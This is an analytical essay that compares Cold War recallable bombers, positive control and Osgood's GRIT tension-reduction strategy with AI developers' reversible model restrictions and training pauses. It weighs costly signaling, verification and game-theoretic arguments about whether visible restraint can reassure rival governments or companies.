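# Recallable bombers and reversible AI restrictions: can a developer's visible restraint calm a dispute?

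## What recalling bombers was meant to do, and the equivalent move for an AI developer

Strategic bombers are long-range aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons to another country. During the Cold War, American planners valued them in a crisis because the other side could watch them and commanders could call them back before they did any harm. An AI developer can also publicly hold back something dangerous and later reverse that decision. It can take a model out of service, limit what the model will do, or stop training the next one. The question is whether such a step can calm a dispute as people hoped a returning bomber would, and what changes when the other side cannot check it.

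The question became practical in 2026. In June, the American developer Anthropic withdrew its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under a government order that it disagreed with, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In August, its competitor OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic was obeying the law and OpenAI wanted time to secure its research systems; neither was trying to reassure an adversary. Still, both showed that a leading developer can stop and restart within weeks, and outsiders now have to decide how to interpret such pauses.

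### Launching early without deciding on war

Recallable bombers were meant to give a president more time to decide whether to retaliate. An intercontinental missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Once officers had detected and assessed the attack, a president would have less than ten minutes to decide on a reply. Nobody could recall American missiles after launch, and the land-based ones would leave their silos about two minutes after the order reached the crews.

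Bombers parked on their runways were easy targets. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a force deters an attack only if it can survive one and strike back, and that much of the American bomber force might be unable to do so. He cited congressional testimony that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about four percent of the time, often without bombs on board, although many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air. A commander who feared losing the force on the ground had good reason to launch it at the first sign of attack, even though that sign might be false.

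The Air Force's solution was to separate launching from attacking. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* described the scheme to the heads of the other services in 1958. Before take-off, crews were told to fly to a given point on their route and turn back there unless they received a "go" word. The memorandum called this "Fail Safe"; the Air Force also called it positive control. It differs from a recall, which is an order to bombers already in the air to turn back before they reach a target. A recall works only if somebody sends it and the crew hears it. Under positive control, a crew that hears nothing goes home, even if the reason is a broken radio. In the Air Force's tests the "go" word reached 95 percent of the aircraft. The remaining crews would have turned back even in a real war, and the Air Force accepted that loss.

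The chief of staff expected the new warning radars to produce false targets, and he did not want to respond to one with missiles that "could not be turned back". He wrote that bombers could take off on the same doubtful evidence "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". From March 1958, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, had instructions to launch the alert force automatically in a defense emergency.

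The phrase "without the slightest risk" was too strong. Burr (2010), introducing declassified Air Force films for the National Security Archive, notes that the official account left out how far bomber crews could have acted on their own. He cites Don Clawson, a former pilot, who recalled that no electronic lock stopped a B-52 crew from arming and dropping its weapons. Positive control was a rule that depended on the crews' obedience. Flying armed bombers around the clock was also dangerous. The practice ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

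The rule gave a government hours to change its mind. A jet bomber flying at about 500 miles an hour needs eight to ten hours to cover four or five thousand miles, and its government can recall it for most of that time. Burr describes a trial in late 1958 in which one air division in Maine kept nuclear bombers constantly aloft for three months on a route over Canada and Greenland. Headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and the crews kept to their route. A different message would have committed them to combat.

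The Air Force also wanted Moscow to know about the flights. According to Air Force Magazine (2011), Strategic Air Command's chief, General Thomas Power, publicly announced the airborne alert in January 1961, and at times 12 armed bombers were in the air at once. Radar could detect aircraft in flight, and satellites could photograph bases where ground crews were loading weapons. The U.S. Air Force's later doctrine, *Nuclear Operations* (1998), notes that an adversary may observe each stage of a bomber alert, while a land-based missile is hard to use for posturing because nobody can recall or destroy it after launch. But neither radar nor satellites could show a crew's orders, so a bomber heading for its turning point would have looked the same to a Soviet radar operator as one heading for its target, until one of them turned.

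### Time for the sender, reassurance for the rival

Writers on bombers often conflate two benefits. The first is that the side that owns the aircraft gains time. The economist Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, started from the remark that war is caused by decisions, not accidents. A government with part of its retaliatory force safely in the air is under less pressure to decide on ambiguous evidence, because it can wait without losing the ability to reply. This would hold even if the flights were secret. The second benefit is reassurance, which depends on the other side knowing about the flights. Schelling thought that if the Soviet leaders knew Washington could wait, they had less cause to fear a hasty American strike, and so less cause to strike first.

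The other benefit is reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one does not intend to harm it. A side can try to do this by recalling its bombers or by standing them down, which means taking them off alert on the ground so that launching them again takes longer. A stand-down reassures a rival only if the rival knows about it. Bringing bombers back also gives up some of what the launch had gained, since they are vulnerable again on the runway. Schelling discussed this difficulty as "synchronized relaxation". Suppose both sides have gone on extraordinary alert after an accident, and both now realize it was an accident. Each would like to relax, but the first to do so is exposed to the other. Schelling wanted governments to work out in advance a schedule for relaxing together. He also thought that in such a crisis they might briefly accept a degree of surveillance they would ordinarily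 refuse, with observers present to report home what they saw.

The posture that gives a government the most time does not reassure its rival the most. Armed bombers flying near the enemy's border cannot be destroyed on the ground, but they are also well placed to attack. Burr notes that airborne alert was consistent with having the option of a preemptive strike, since the bombers would already be closer to their targets.

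Reassurance also has to be distinguished from threats, which is hard to do from the literature on bombers because most of what it calls signalling is threatening. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Importance of the Nuclear Triad* describes bombers as a visible signal of "intent and resolve". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bombers as Communicators*, a retired commander of the bomber force recommended putting them on alert to show that the United States is getting serious. The Diplomat's *Strategic Bombers* does discuss de-escalation, but its example is sending bombers forward "as a coercive measure". Even the word "recall" is used for a threat in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, where three officers recommend pulling the new B-21 bomber out of a conventional war and back to nuclear duty as a strong coercive signal.

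Threats and reassurance can belong to one sequence. 

Loading the bombers, moving them to forward bases and flying them near the rival are separate steps, as 19FortyFive (2022) points out, and each one leaves room to stop and back down. But the reassurance comes from backing down, which the article covers much less than escalation.

### How arms treaties counted bombers

Negotiators wrote the belief that bombers are less dangerous than missiles into arms treaties. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads, and many bombers counted for fewer warheads than they could carry. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* gives the rules:

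- An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, for the first 150 such aircraft. A Soviet one counted as eight, for the first 180.
- Above those numbers, each aircraft counted as the full number of cruise missiles for which it was equipped.
- A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons, such as gravity bombs, counted as one warhead.

A separate ceiling allowed no more than 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, so a side that wanted its full 6,000 had to assign at least 1,100 to bombers.

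The discount was an American aim. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, gives three reasons for it: bombers are slower than missiles, their commanders can recall them, and they have to get past air defenses that no treaty limited. He calls this preference a central feature of American arms control policy for some 40 years. Only one of the reasons concerns recall, and all three reflect what American negotiators believed. Their beliefs are weaker evidence that recalling bombers calms a dispute than a Soviet leader's relief at seeing bombers turn around.

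The successor treaty, New START, is even weaker evidence, although its counting rule looks more generous. It counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. Pifer explains that neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so the negotiators had no actual load to count and settled on a somewhat arbitrary figure. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) objected that a country could use the warheads it saved on paper to put more real ones on fast missiles, which leave the least time to think. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, notes that no legally binding limits on American and Russian nuclear forces remain.

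### What a developer can hold back

A developer's nearest equivalents are restrictions, which limit a model already in use, and pauses, which temporarily halt training or developing a model.

The bluntest restriction is withdrawal, where the developer switches a model off for everyone. Customers notice immediately. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, the programmer Willison (2026) had a script sending the model a greeting about once a minute, and it received an error message just one greeting after a cheerful answer.

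A developer can also leave the model running and block some of its functions. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop the model from answering when a request appears to seek help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to catch many harmless requests too, as a safety margin, and users receive a notice when a request to Fable 5 is blocked. Blocking can also be hidden. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had to walk back a covert limit on using the model for AI research in the week of its release. A hidden limit like this is no use as a signal to outsiders, because even the model's users cannot see it.

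The developer can also limit who may use the model. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Bombers have no real parallel to this, because an aircraft is either in the air or at its base, while a developer can restrict the same underlying model for the public and leave it much less restricted for a few partners at the same time.

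A training pause affects only unfinished models, so it is closer to stopping an aircraft production line than to recalling aircraft. OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by having its attempts scored, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold afterward.

A developer could take all of these steps without restricting internal deployment, which is its own use of its models, including versions the public cannot access. Some of the danger may come from this internal use. OpenAI cited the growing risks of developing and testing models internally as a reason for slowing down.

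The parties that restraint is meant to calm also vary. In a dispute between states, each government fears what the other could do with the models built by companies on its territory. This case is the most like the Cold War. A developer can also be in dispute with its own government, as Anthropic was in June over whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. In that case, the government can order the developer to act. Developers can also be in dispute with each other. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly diverging on how to manage safety risks. OpenAI had introduced new safety practices over its upcoming Astra model, while Anthropic held that its own most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in its latest report were followed. In that dispute, each company may fear an accident at the other, or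 just falling behind it.

### Signals, cheap talk and checking

A signal is anything one side does or says that lets the other side infer something it cannot observe directly, such as an intention. Suppose a man's neighbor is afraid of his dog. If he tells her he will keep it in, that is cheap talk, because saying so costs him nothing and he could say it just as easily if he meant to let the dog roam. If he pays for a fence, he sends a costly signal. The fence is evidence that he is sincere, since an owner who wanted the dog loose would be wasting his money. Verification is the neighbor's ability to check for herself that the fence is sound and the gate is shut. If all this convinces her that he means her no harm, he has reassured her. Walking the dog along the boundary to keep her off his lawn would instead be deterrence.

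A restraint that is visible today can be lifted next week. Schelling saw the same problem in threats between states. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he called communicating one's own intentions "the hardest part" and observed that nations sometimes bluff and sometimes make a threat sincerely but then change their minds. Promises of restraint can fail in both ways. A costly signal helps guard against bluffing, but it helps less when a sincere sender later changes its mind, so the rival also needs to be able to keep checking.

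How well a restriction or pause can reassure a rival, as recalling bombers was meant to, depends on four properties. It has to be visible to the rival as well as to the developer's customers. It has to be slow enough to undo that it leaves a warning margin, the time a rival has to respond between noticing that restraint has ended and the point when harm can follow. With bombers, that margin could run to hours. The restraint also has to address what the rival fears. Withdrawing a public model does little to reassure a government worried about the developer's unreleased models, just as landing bombers does little to reassure one worried about missiles. Finally, whoever sends the signal has to control the threat. An American president could order the bombers home and keep the missiles in their silos, but a developer can answer only for its own models.

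## The case that visible, reversible restraint can calm a dispute

The best-known plan for ending a hostile stand-off through one-sided steps is graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), which the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). In an arms race, each side takes steps on its own initiative, and each step provokes another. Osgood thought two rivals could reduce tension the same way. One side makes a small conciliatory move without waiting for a treaty, and if the other side reciprocates, the first makes a somewhat larger one.

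A government can make the first move more safely if it can reverse it. A government that fears exploitation will not begin with a large concession it can never take back, so each side waits for the other to go first. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side taking it, but large and indisputable enough to convince the other side that something had changed. If nothing came of it, the government could return to its old policy without losing much.

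A GRIT initiative is reversible in a different sense from a bomber's flight, because a government that reverses one withdraws its restraint rather than a threat. Osgood's supporters accept that risk because they think no one would take a first step otherwise.

### Osgood's rules

By 1983 Osgood had ten rules, several of which protect the side that goes first. It must keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack. It should enlarge its steps only as the rival responds, and spread them over different fields and regions so that it never becomes weak in any one.

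Other rules are meant to draw a reply. The government announces each step in advance, describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond in some form. Osgood advised against specifying the exact response, because the invitation then starts to sound like a demand. He also thought threats and conciliation could not be mixed, since each destroys the credibility of the other. By that standard, a bomber alert that begins as a show of force is a poor way to reassure a rival, even if the aircraft later return to base.

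GRIT's remaining rules are about proving sincerity. The government carries out the step on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing, makes it as easy to verify as possible, and continues its initiatives for a considerable time even if the rival doesn't respond. It has to be able to reverse its restraint but be slow to do so, and this patience is much of what separates the policy from mere talk.

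Osgood became more cautious over time. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that by 1980 his criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover if the other side defects.

### The 1963 test halt

Supporters' main historical example began on June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) announced that the United States would not resume testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another state did so first. He said the pledge was no substitute for a treaty but hoped it would help achieve one.

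The halt was public and conditional, and Washington could have ended it at any time. It covered the tests that outsiders could most easily detect. Underground tests were harder to detect, and according to the Hoover Institution, Western leaders had sometimes suggested stopping atmospheric tests while the two sides negotiated a verification system for the rest.

Five days later, by Osgood's account, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev welcomed the halt and said he had ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers. Negotiators had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow within ten days of the speech, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August. The Belfer Center article also lists reciprocal cuts in defense budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni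 called the episode "the Kennedy experiment". Osgood judged that each side had answered most of the other's moves roughly in proportion.

There is also direct evidence of the rival's reaction, which is rare in this subject. CFR's *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* reports that Khrushchev warmly praised Kennedy's speech to the American diplomat Averell Harriman. In the United States, the Columbus Dispatch called it an "appeasement cue".

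It is much less clear that the halt caused what followed. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) quotes a letter Khrushchev had sent seven months earlier, saying it was time to end nuclear tests "once and for all". In his speech, Kennedy announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the treaty to the shock of the Cuban crisis and to Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. The halt probably helped a relationship that was already improving, so it is weaker evidence that a similar step could improve one that was getting worse.

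It was also not a planned trial of GRIT. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, but this does not show that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech.

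By autumn the exchange was stalling, partly because it had worked, according to the Etzioni passages reprinted in the Clinton St. Quarterly. Moscow began making its own offers, and Washington had to match them or lose the goodwill. West Germany was objecting, and an election year was coming. A sender therefore needs a second and third step ready before it takes the first. Bidgood also counts George H. W. Bush among the presidents who used GRIT, and Bush's initiatives included the 1991 bomber stand-down.

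### Laboratory tests

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in laboratory games. In one experiment, 96 people, half of them women, played repeated rounds in which they could cooperate with or exploit a simulated player. For the first ten rounds, the simulated player cooperated half the time. In the next block, it continued this way with a control group, but told the GRIT group that it would be conciliatory and then kept its word, with some retaliation. In the last block, it always cooperated with both groups.

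People in the GRIT group cooperated more than the control group in the second block, and still did in the third, when the opponent no longer punished exploitation. This was true even of people who moved second, who could most easily exploit a cooperative opponent. A government or company that restrains itself first faces a rival in that same position.

Another experiment suggests that retaliation matters, though the evidence is mixed. Players first penalized an opponent, which retaliated to varying degrees and later sent them honest promises to cooperate. Players who had received a penalty equal to their own cooperated more at first than those who had received a different one. The effect soon faded, and the researchers suspected this was because the opponent never punished players for exploiting its promises. But an opponent that had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse than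 one that had retaliated equally.

Such games leave out much of what makes real disputes hard. Players didn't have to wonder whether a cooperative move was fake, had little to lose, and met the same opponent many times. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers might show good intentions, points out that signaling results depend on enough repeated interaction between the same parties. A government and a foreign developer may deal with each other over only one incident.

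### Versions for AI developers

Governments want to use AI for national security without making other governments fear for their own, as Brundage writes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a rival that might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. Such a rival is unlikely to be sure that this power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Restraint therefore need not convince the rival completely. It may only have to make attacking look worse than holding off until the balance of power changes. Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States was about to gain such power and would use it that way.

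The fullest list of what AI companies and governments could do is in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They worried that governments and companies competing over AI would misread one another and escalate by accident, so they proposed costly signals, which they sort into four kinds by how and when the sender bears the cost. A company could publicly commit to testing its models, invest in testing facilities or in models that are easier to interpret, or submit to continuing verification. Data center operators could account for how their AI chips are used.

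Few of these are restrictions or pauses. *Decoding Intentions* comes closest with its case study of Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The paper interprets this as a willingness to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release had set off, even at the cost of possible revenue. It contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which launched GPT-4 and published a "system card" describing the model's risks at the same time. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. But outsiders can't see that a company is holding back a product unless it tells them, so Osgood would have wanted Anthropic to announce its restraint beforehand.

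CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that a signal can be stronger when public and private senders act together. According to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), a later op-ed by Daniels about President Biden's executive order on AI stresses the need for clear signals in AI policy.

Between competing developers there is a further obstacle, since whoever holds back alone may lose customers and investors. Some proposals therefore have several companies move together, which resembles Schelling's synchronized relaxation more than Osgood's lone first step. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes the following sequence:

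1. Developers or auditors test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers analyze the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rest on public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests all their models, or law. The main legal difficulty is that competitors who agree to hold back their work may be breaking antitrust rules against collusion. One advantage over an improvised gesture is that everyone knows beforehand what starts and ends a pause, so rivals have less reason to look for a hidden motive.

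*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a gentler approach in which developers agree to a minimum gap between major releases, perhaps two weeks at first. They would lengthen the gap by two weeks after each release until it reached a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks, and spend the extra time on safety testing. If one of them cheated, the others could shorten the gap again. The early steps would require little sacrifice, as in GRIT, and anyone could check the release dates. But a release date does not show when a developer finished training a model or began using it internally, so a company could follow the release schedule while still developing models as fast as it could in private.

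### A 60-day block

Suppose a government accuses a foreign developer of supplying the AI model that hackers used against its hospitals. The developer admits no fault. To calm the dispute, it announces that in a week it will block the model from writing code that exploits software flaws, and keep the block in place for 60 days. Every two weeks it will publish how many requests it blocked, which customers it exempted, and any changes it made.

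The developer also says what would lead it to extend the block for another 60 days, such as the government sharing technical evidence from the attacks or a developer in that country adopting a similar block. Following Osgood's advice, it adds that other steps in the same spirit would count too.

The block begins on the promised day, although the government has said nothing. Security companies complain because they used the blocked function to test their clients' systems. In the fifth week, the government hands over records from two hospitals. The developer extends the block as promised and goes a little further by inviting testers the government trusts to try to get around it. Each side has now done something the other asked for without giving up much.

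If officials don't reply within the 60 days, the developer is in a harder position. They may doubt that the block is real, or they may accept it without offering anything in return. Under GRIT, the developer would continue with steps of about the same size. But the developer had tied an extension to a reply, so extending anyway would suggest that its conditions mean little. Lifting the block could look like retaliation. The developer can avoid some of these problems by saying at the outset what it will do if nobody replies, such as keeping a narrower block in place for another month.

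Keeping a restraint in place is expensive for a company whose competitors offer the blocked function, but critics may take the end of the restraint as proof that it was never sincere, and they will then be harder to convince next time. When Anthropic weakened one of its core safety principles in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

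### The risk of exploitation

A rival that accepts a small concession and gives nothing back gains little, and the sender can decline to make a larger one. Osgood argued that every policy in the nuclear age carries risk, including doing nothing, and that GRIT's risk "comes in small packages". The sender also keeps enough strength to deter an attack. Kennedy's halt left the American arsenal intact and allowed underground testing to continue. In the 60-day example, the developer loses some business but keeps its model and can restore the function afterward.

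This is a good answer about the first step but a less convincing one about later steps. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaved well over small matters will do so when the stakes are higher, and the stakes rise with every round. Small steps also prove little, since an insincere sender can take them without giving up much. Trust has to build over many exchanges, and a crisis may not leave time for them.

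GRIT also needs a rival who is willing to respond. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, a critique from the 1960s, the sociologist Horowitz argued that GRIT's advocates were counting on the Soviets to follow and on officials to behave rationally under stress. He was sympathetic to the idea and gave it some credit for the hotline and the test ban. But if GRIT works only with a rival who already wants to calm down, it can help that rival do so but will not change the mind of a determined one.

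Osgood's advice to retain strength is also harder for an AI developer to follow. A test halt did not touch the weapons that gave the superpowers their strength, whereas a developer's strength is largely its lead over competitors. The developer can fully restore a function it has blocked, but it cannot recover two months of training it gave up while others carried on. The argument for small concessions therefore supports restrictions better than it supports pauses.

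The strength a developer keeps may also be what its rival fears. In the example, the developer's own staff could still use an unblocked version of the model. According to CSET, an AI-driven cyberattack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face has since prompted Toner to argue in a Fortune op-ed that oversight must cover the advanced systems companies use internally.

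## The case that restraint which can be undone unseen reassures nobody

An insincere sender can usually take Osgood's small first steps as easily as a sincere one, so they are weak evidence of sincerity. The evidence is even weaker if the sender can lift the restraint without anyone noticing. A developer could then announce a pause in training, secretly resume the next day and still get credit for pausing.

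Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassuring a rival is generally harder than threatening one. A state that means to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on doing so, because its reputation would suffer only if it backed down, but a state that means no harm usually has to give something up to prove it. Cutting its army, for instance, makes it more vulnerable to its other enemies. Peaceful states may therefore prefer smaller gestures, which hostile states can copy with less sacrifice.

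### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, as when they mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders do not always behave this way.

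*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s on making American commitments believable. A sender ties its hands by accepting a penalty for breaking a promise, which changes what it will later want to do. Money already spent, a sunk cost, doesn't change that, so it can only give the rival evidence about the sender's motives. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between signaling and commitment, which scholars had often confused. A rival may not need to know whether a developer is sincere if the developer would face a large enough penalty for breaking its word.

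Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of costly signal by asking when the sender pays and whether its later conduct changes the cost. In his military examples, building a US nuclear base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, and the base's upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a state that goes to war recovers some of the expense through lower losses. The table applies the same scheme to an AI developer.

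| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building a laboratory where outsiders can test its models |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Paying for years of outside audits under a contract it cannot cancel |
| Tied-hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Losing its reputation for honesty |
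| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Leaving a deposit with a neutral party |

Most AI restrictions carry installment costs, which build up while the restriction lasts. A developer that withdraws a model loses sales every day until the model returns, and permanently loses any customers who don't come back. Blocking a few functions costs less because most customers can carry on as before, but the developer has to build and run the classifiers that do it. Limiting a model to trusted partners gives up only the sales to everyone else. A pause leaves researchers and chips idle, unless the developer finds other work for them, and it gives competitors time to catch up, a loss that becomes a sunk cost as the time passes.

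Announcing any of these steps publicly adds a tied-hands cost, because the developer will look dishonest if it is caught cheating. None of the steps carries a reducible cost unless the developer also arranges to get something back for keeping its word.

Quek notes that the sender of a signal may stop incurring some installment costs, and he thinks such signals may need a tied-hands cost to support them. Nearly all AI restrictions have this weakness. A developer that secretly resumes training no longer gives anything up, but its rival still gives it credit for pausing. Cheating on a model's public withdrawal is harder because customers would notice if the model came back, but the developer could still sell access privately or use the model itself.

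Quek also tested how people react to each kind of cost. In December 2017, he ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each person read that one country had threatened war over a disputed territory, and that sending the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

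| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low-cost threats were no more credible than free ones, except where the country could recover the cost by following through. With installment costs, even the high-cost threat was not significantly more credible than the free one. That is discouraging for AI restrictions, which mostly carry this kind of cost. Still, 54% of the people who read about a free threat in the sunk-cost experiment found it credible. The experiments tested threats on members of the public, so they are only a rough guide to how officials would react to an assurance.

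### What a rival learns from a move anyone can copy

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the reassurance from a restriction depends on whether insincere developers would copy it. A government thinks there is a 40% chance that a foreign developer is sincere about avoiding harm. It expects that sincere developers would restrict their models 90% of the time in such a dispute, and that insincere ones would do so 80% of the time because nobody can check whether they later undo the restrictions.

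Suppose that, of 100 developers in this position, 40 are sincere and 36 of those restrict their models, as do 48 of the 60 insincere ones. The government sees 84 developers restrict their models, 36 of them sincere, so seeing a restriction raises its estimate of the chance that a developer is sincere only from 40% to 43%.

Now suppose the government can check, and only 10% of insincere developers, or six, restrict their models because the rest expect to get caught. The sincere developers behave as before, so the government sees 42 restrictions, 36 of them sincere. Its belief that a developer who restricts its models is sincere rises to 86%.

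A restriction multiplies the odds that a sender is sincere by the share of sincere senders who restrict, divided by the share of insincere senders who do. Without checking, those shares are 90% and 80%, so the multiplier is about 1.1. With checking, they are 90% and 10%, so it is 9. A rival that starts out more suspicious needs a larger multiplier to reach the same confidence.

Checking also makes inaction look worse. Without checking, four sincere and 12 insincere developers leave their models unrestricted, so the government's belief that such a developer is sincere falls to 25%. With checking, four sincere and 54 insincere developers do so, and the belief falls to 7%. A rule that helps other sincere developers would therefore hurt one that cannot afford a restriction or is not allowed to open its systems to a foreign government.

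A high price can discourage copying too, but only if the restriction costs more than being believed is worth to an insincere developer and less than it is worth to a sincere one. Suppose that convincing the government is worth $50 million to a sincere developer and $20 million to an insincere one. Only the sincere developer will pay for a restriction that costs $30 million. But if deception is worth $80 million to the insincere developer, any price high enough to deter that developer will also deter the sincere one.

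Small, safe concessions reveal little about a state's intentions. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's work on reassurance, a concession builds trust when a hostile state would lose too much by making it. Yoder's discussion of defensive weapons shows how hard such concessions are to find. If defensive weapons are less effective than offensive ones, buying only defensive weapons endangers even a peaceful state, as Kydd acknowledges. If they are more effective, all but the most hostile states will want them anyway.

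Montgomery (2006) similarly concludes in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defense has the advantage, all states have reason to adopt defensive weapons, so only a large concession reveals a peaceful motive. States can show their motives safely only if others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and neither type has the advantage. His examples include Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

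AI models rarely meet Montgomery's conditions. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for staff to fix can also find them for an attacker. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners for defensive work, a foreign government could tell little from the model itself about how those partners would use it.

The rival may also misjudge which concern a restriction is meant to address. Yoder points out that hostile states have reason to pretend that their cooperation concerns the issues their rivals care about most. A developer that blocks help with cyberattacks may be trying to calm a foreign government, but it may also be worried about lawsuits or its own regulators. In that case, the block is only weak evidence of how the developer would treat the foreign government's other concerns.

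### When deception is worth more than sincerity

Patell and Guest write about states rather than developers. Rivals fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely. To prevent an attack, the United States has to convince them that it would respect their independence.

One obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. Restraint today is weak evidence of how a country would behave if it no longer had to fear anyone. And a penalty that seems enormous now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Yoder describes a similar problem in the early 2000s, when American observers could not tell whether China was cooperating because it accepted the American-led order or because it wanted to grow stronger without provoking opposition.

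Another obstacle is the type-shift problem, in which a sender who was sincere at first may stop being so. New leaders may take over, or the existing ones may change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Developers face a version of this problem whenever they change their chief executive or come under pressure from new investors.

Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs fail in this setting. Suppose a rival will attack unless reassured, and the sender would lose 10 from the attack. A sincere sender will give up at most 10 to be believed. An insincere sender will give up as much as 40, because it avoids the same attack and can also exploit its advantage later, which is worth, say, another 30. A sunk cost must therefore exceed 40 to deter the insincere sender, which is far more than the sincere one would accept. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the sender incurs them whatever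 it does later.

The proof depends on deception being worth more than sincerity, which may not be true in an ordinary commercial dispute. An insincere developer that plans to lift a block early may gain only a few weeks' revenue, while a sincere one may value years of access to the other country's market, so only the sincere one may be willing to accept an expensive restriction. The proof applies better to a developer that expects a breakthrough soon and would willingly lose a month's sales to keep regulators away until it has finished training.

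Tying hands can make a rival safe, though usually without showing it who is sincere. In most versions of Patell and Guest's model, both sincere and insincere senders make the promise. If the penalty for breaking it exceeds the value of the advantage, the insincere sender also keeps it, and the rival is safe without knowing which kind of sender it faces. There is an exception in which only the sincere sender promises, but it requires a very large penalty and an insincere sender that fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears war.

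Reputation probably could not provide so large a penalty. Voters may not punish a leader who breaks a promise to an adversary, especially if their country gains from it. Other governments might, but a dominant country may no longer need their cooperation. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. However, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which the prospect of such punishment made assurances credible. A developer's customers may be even more forgiving, since many will be pleased to get the restricted functions back.

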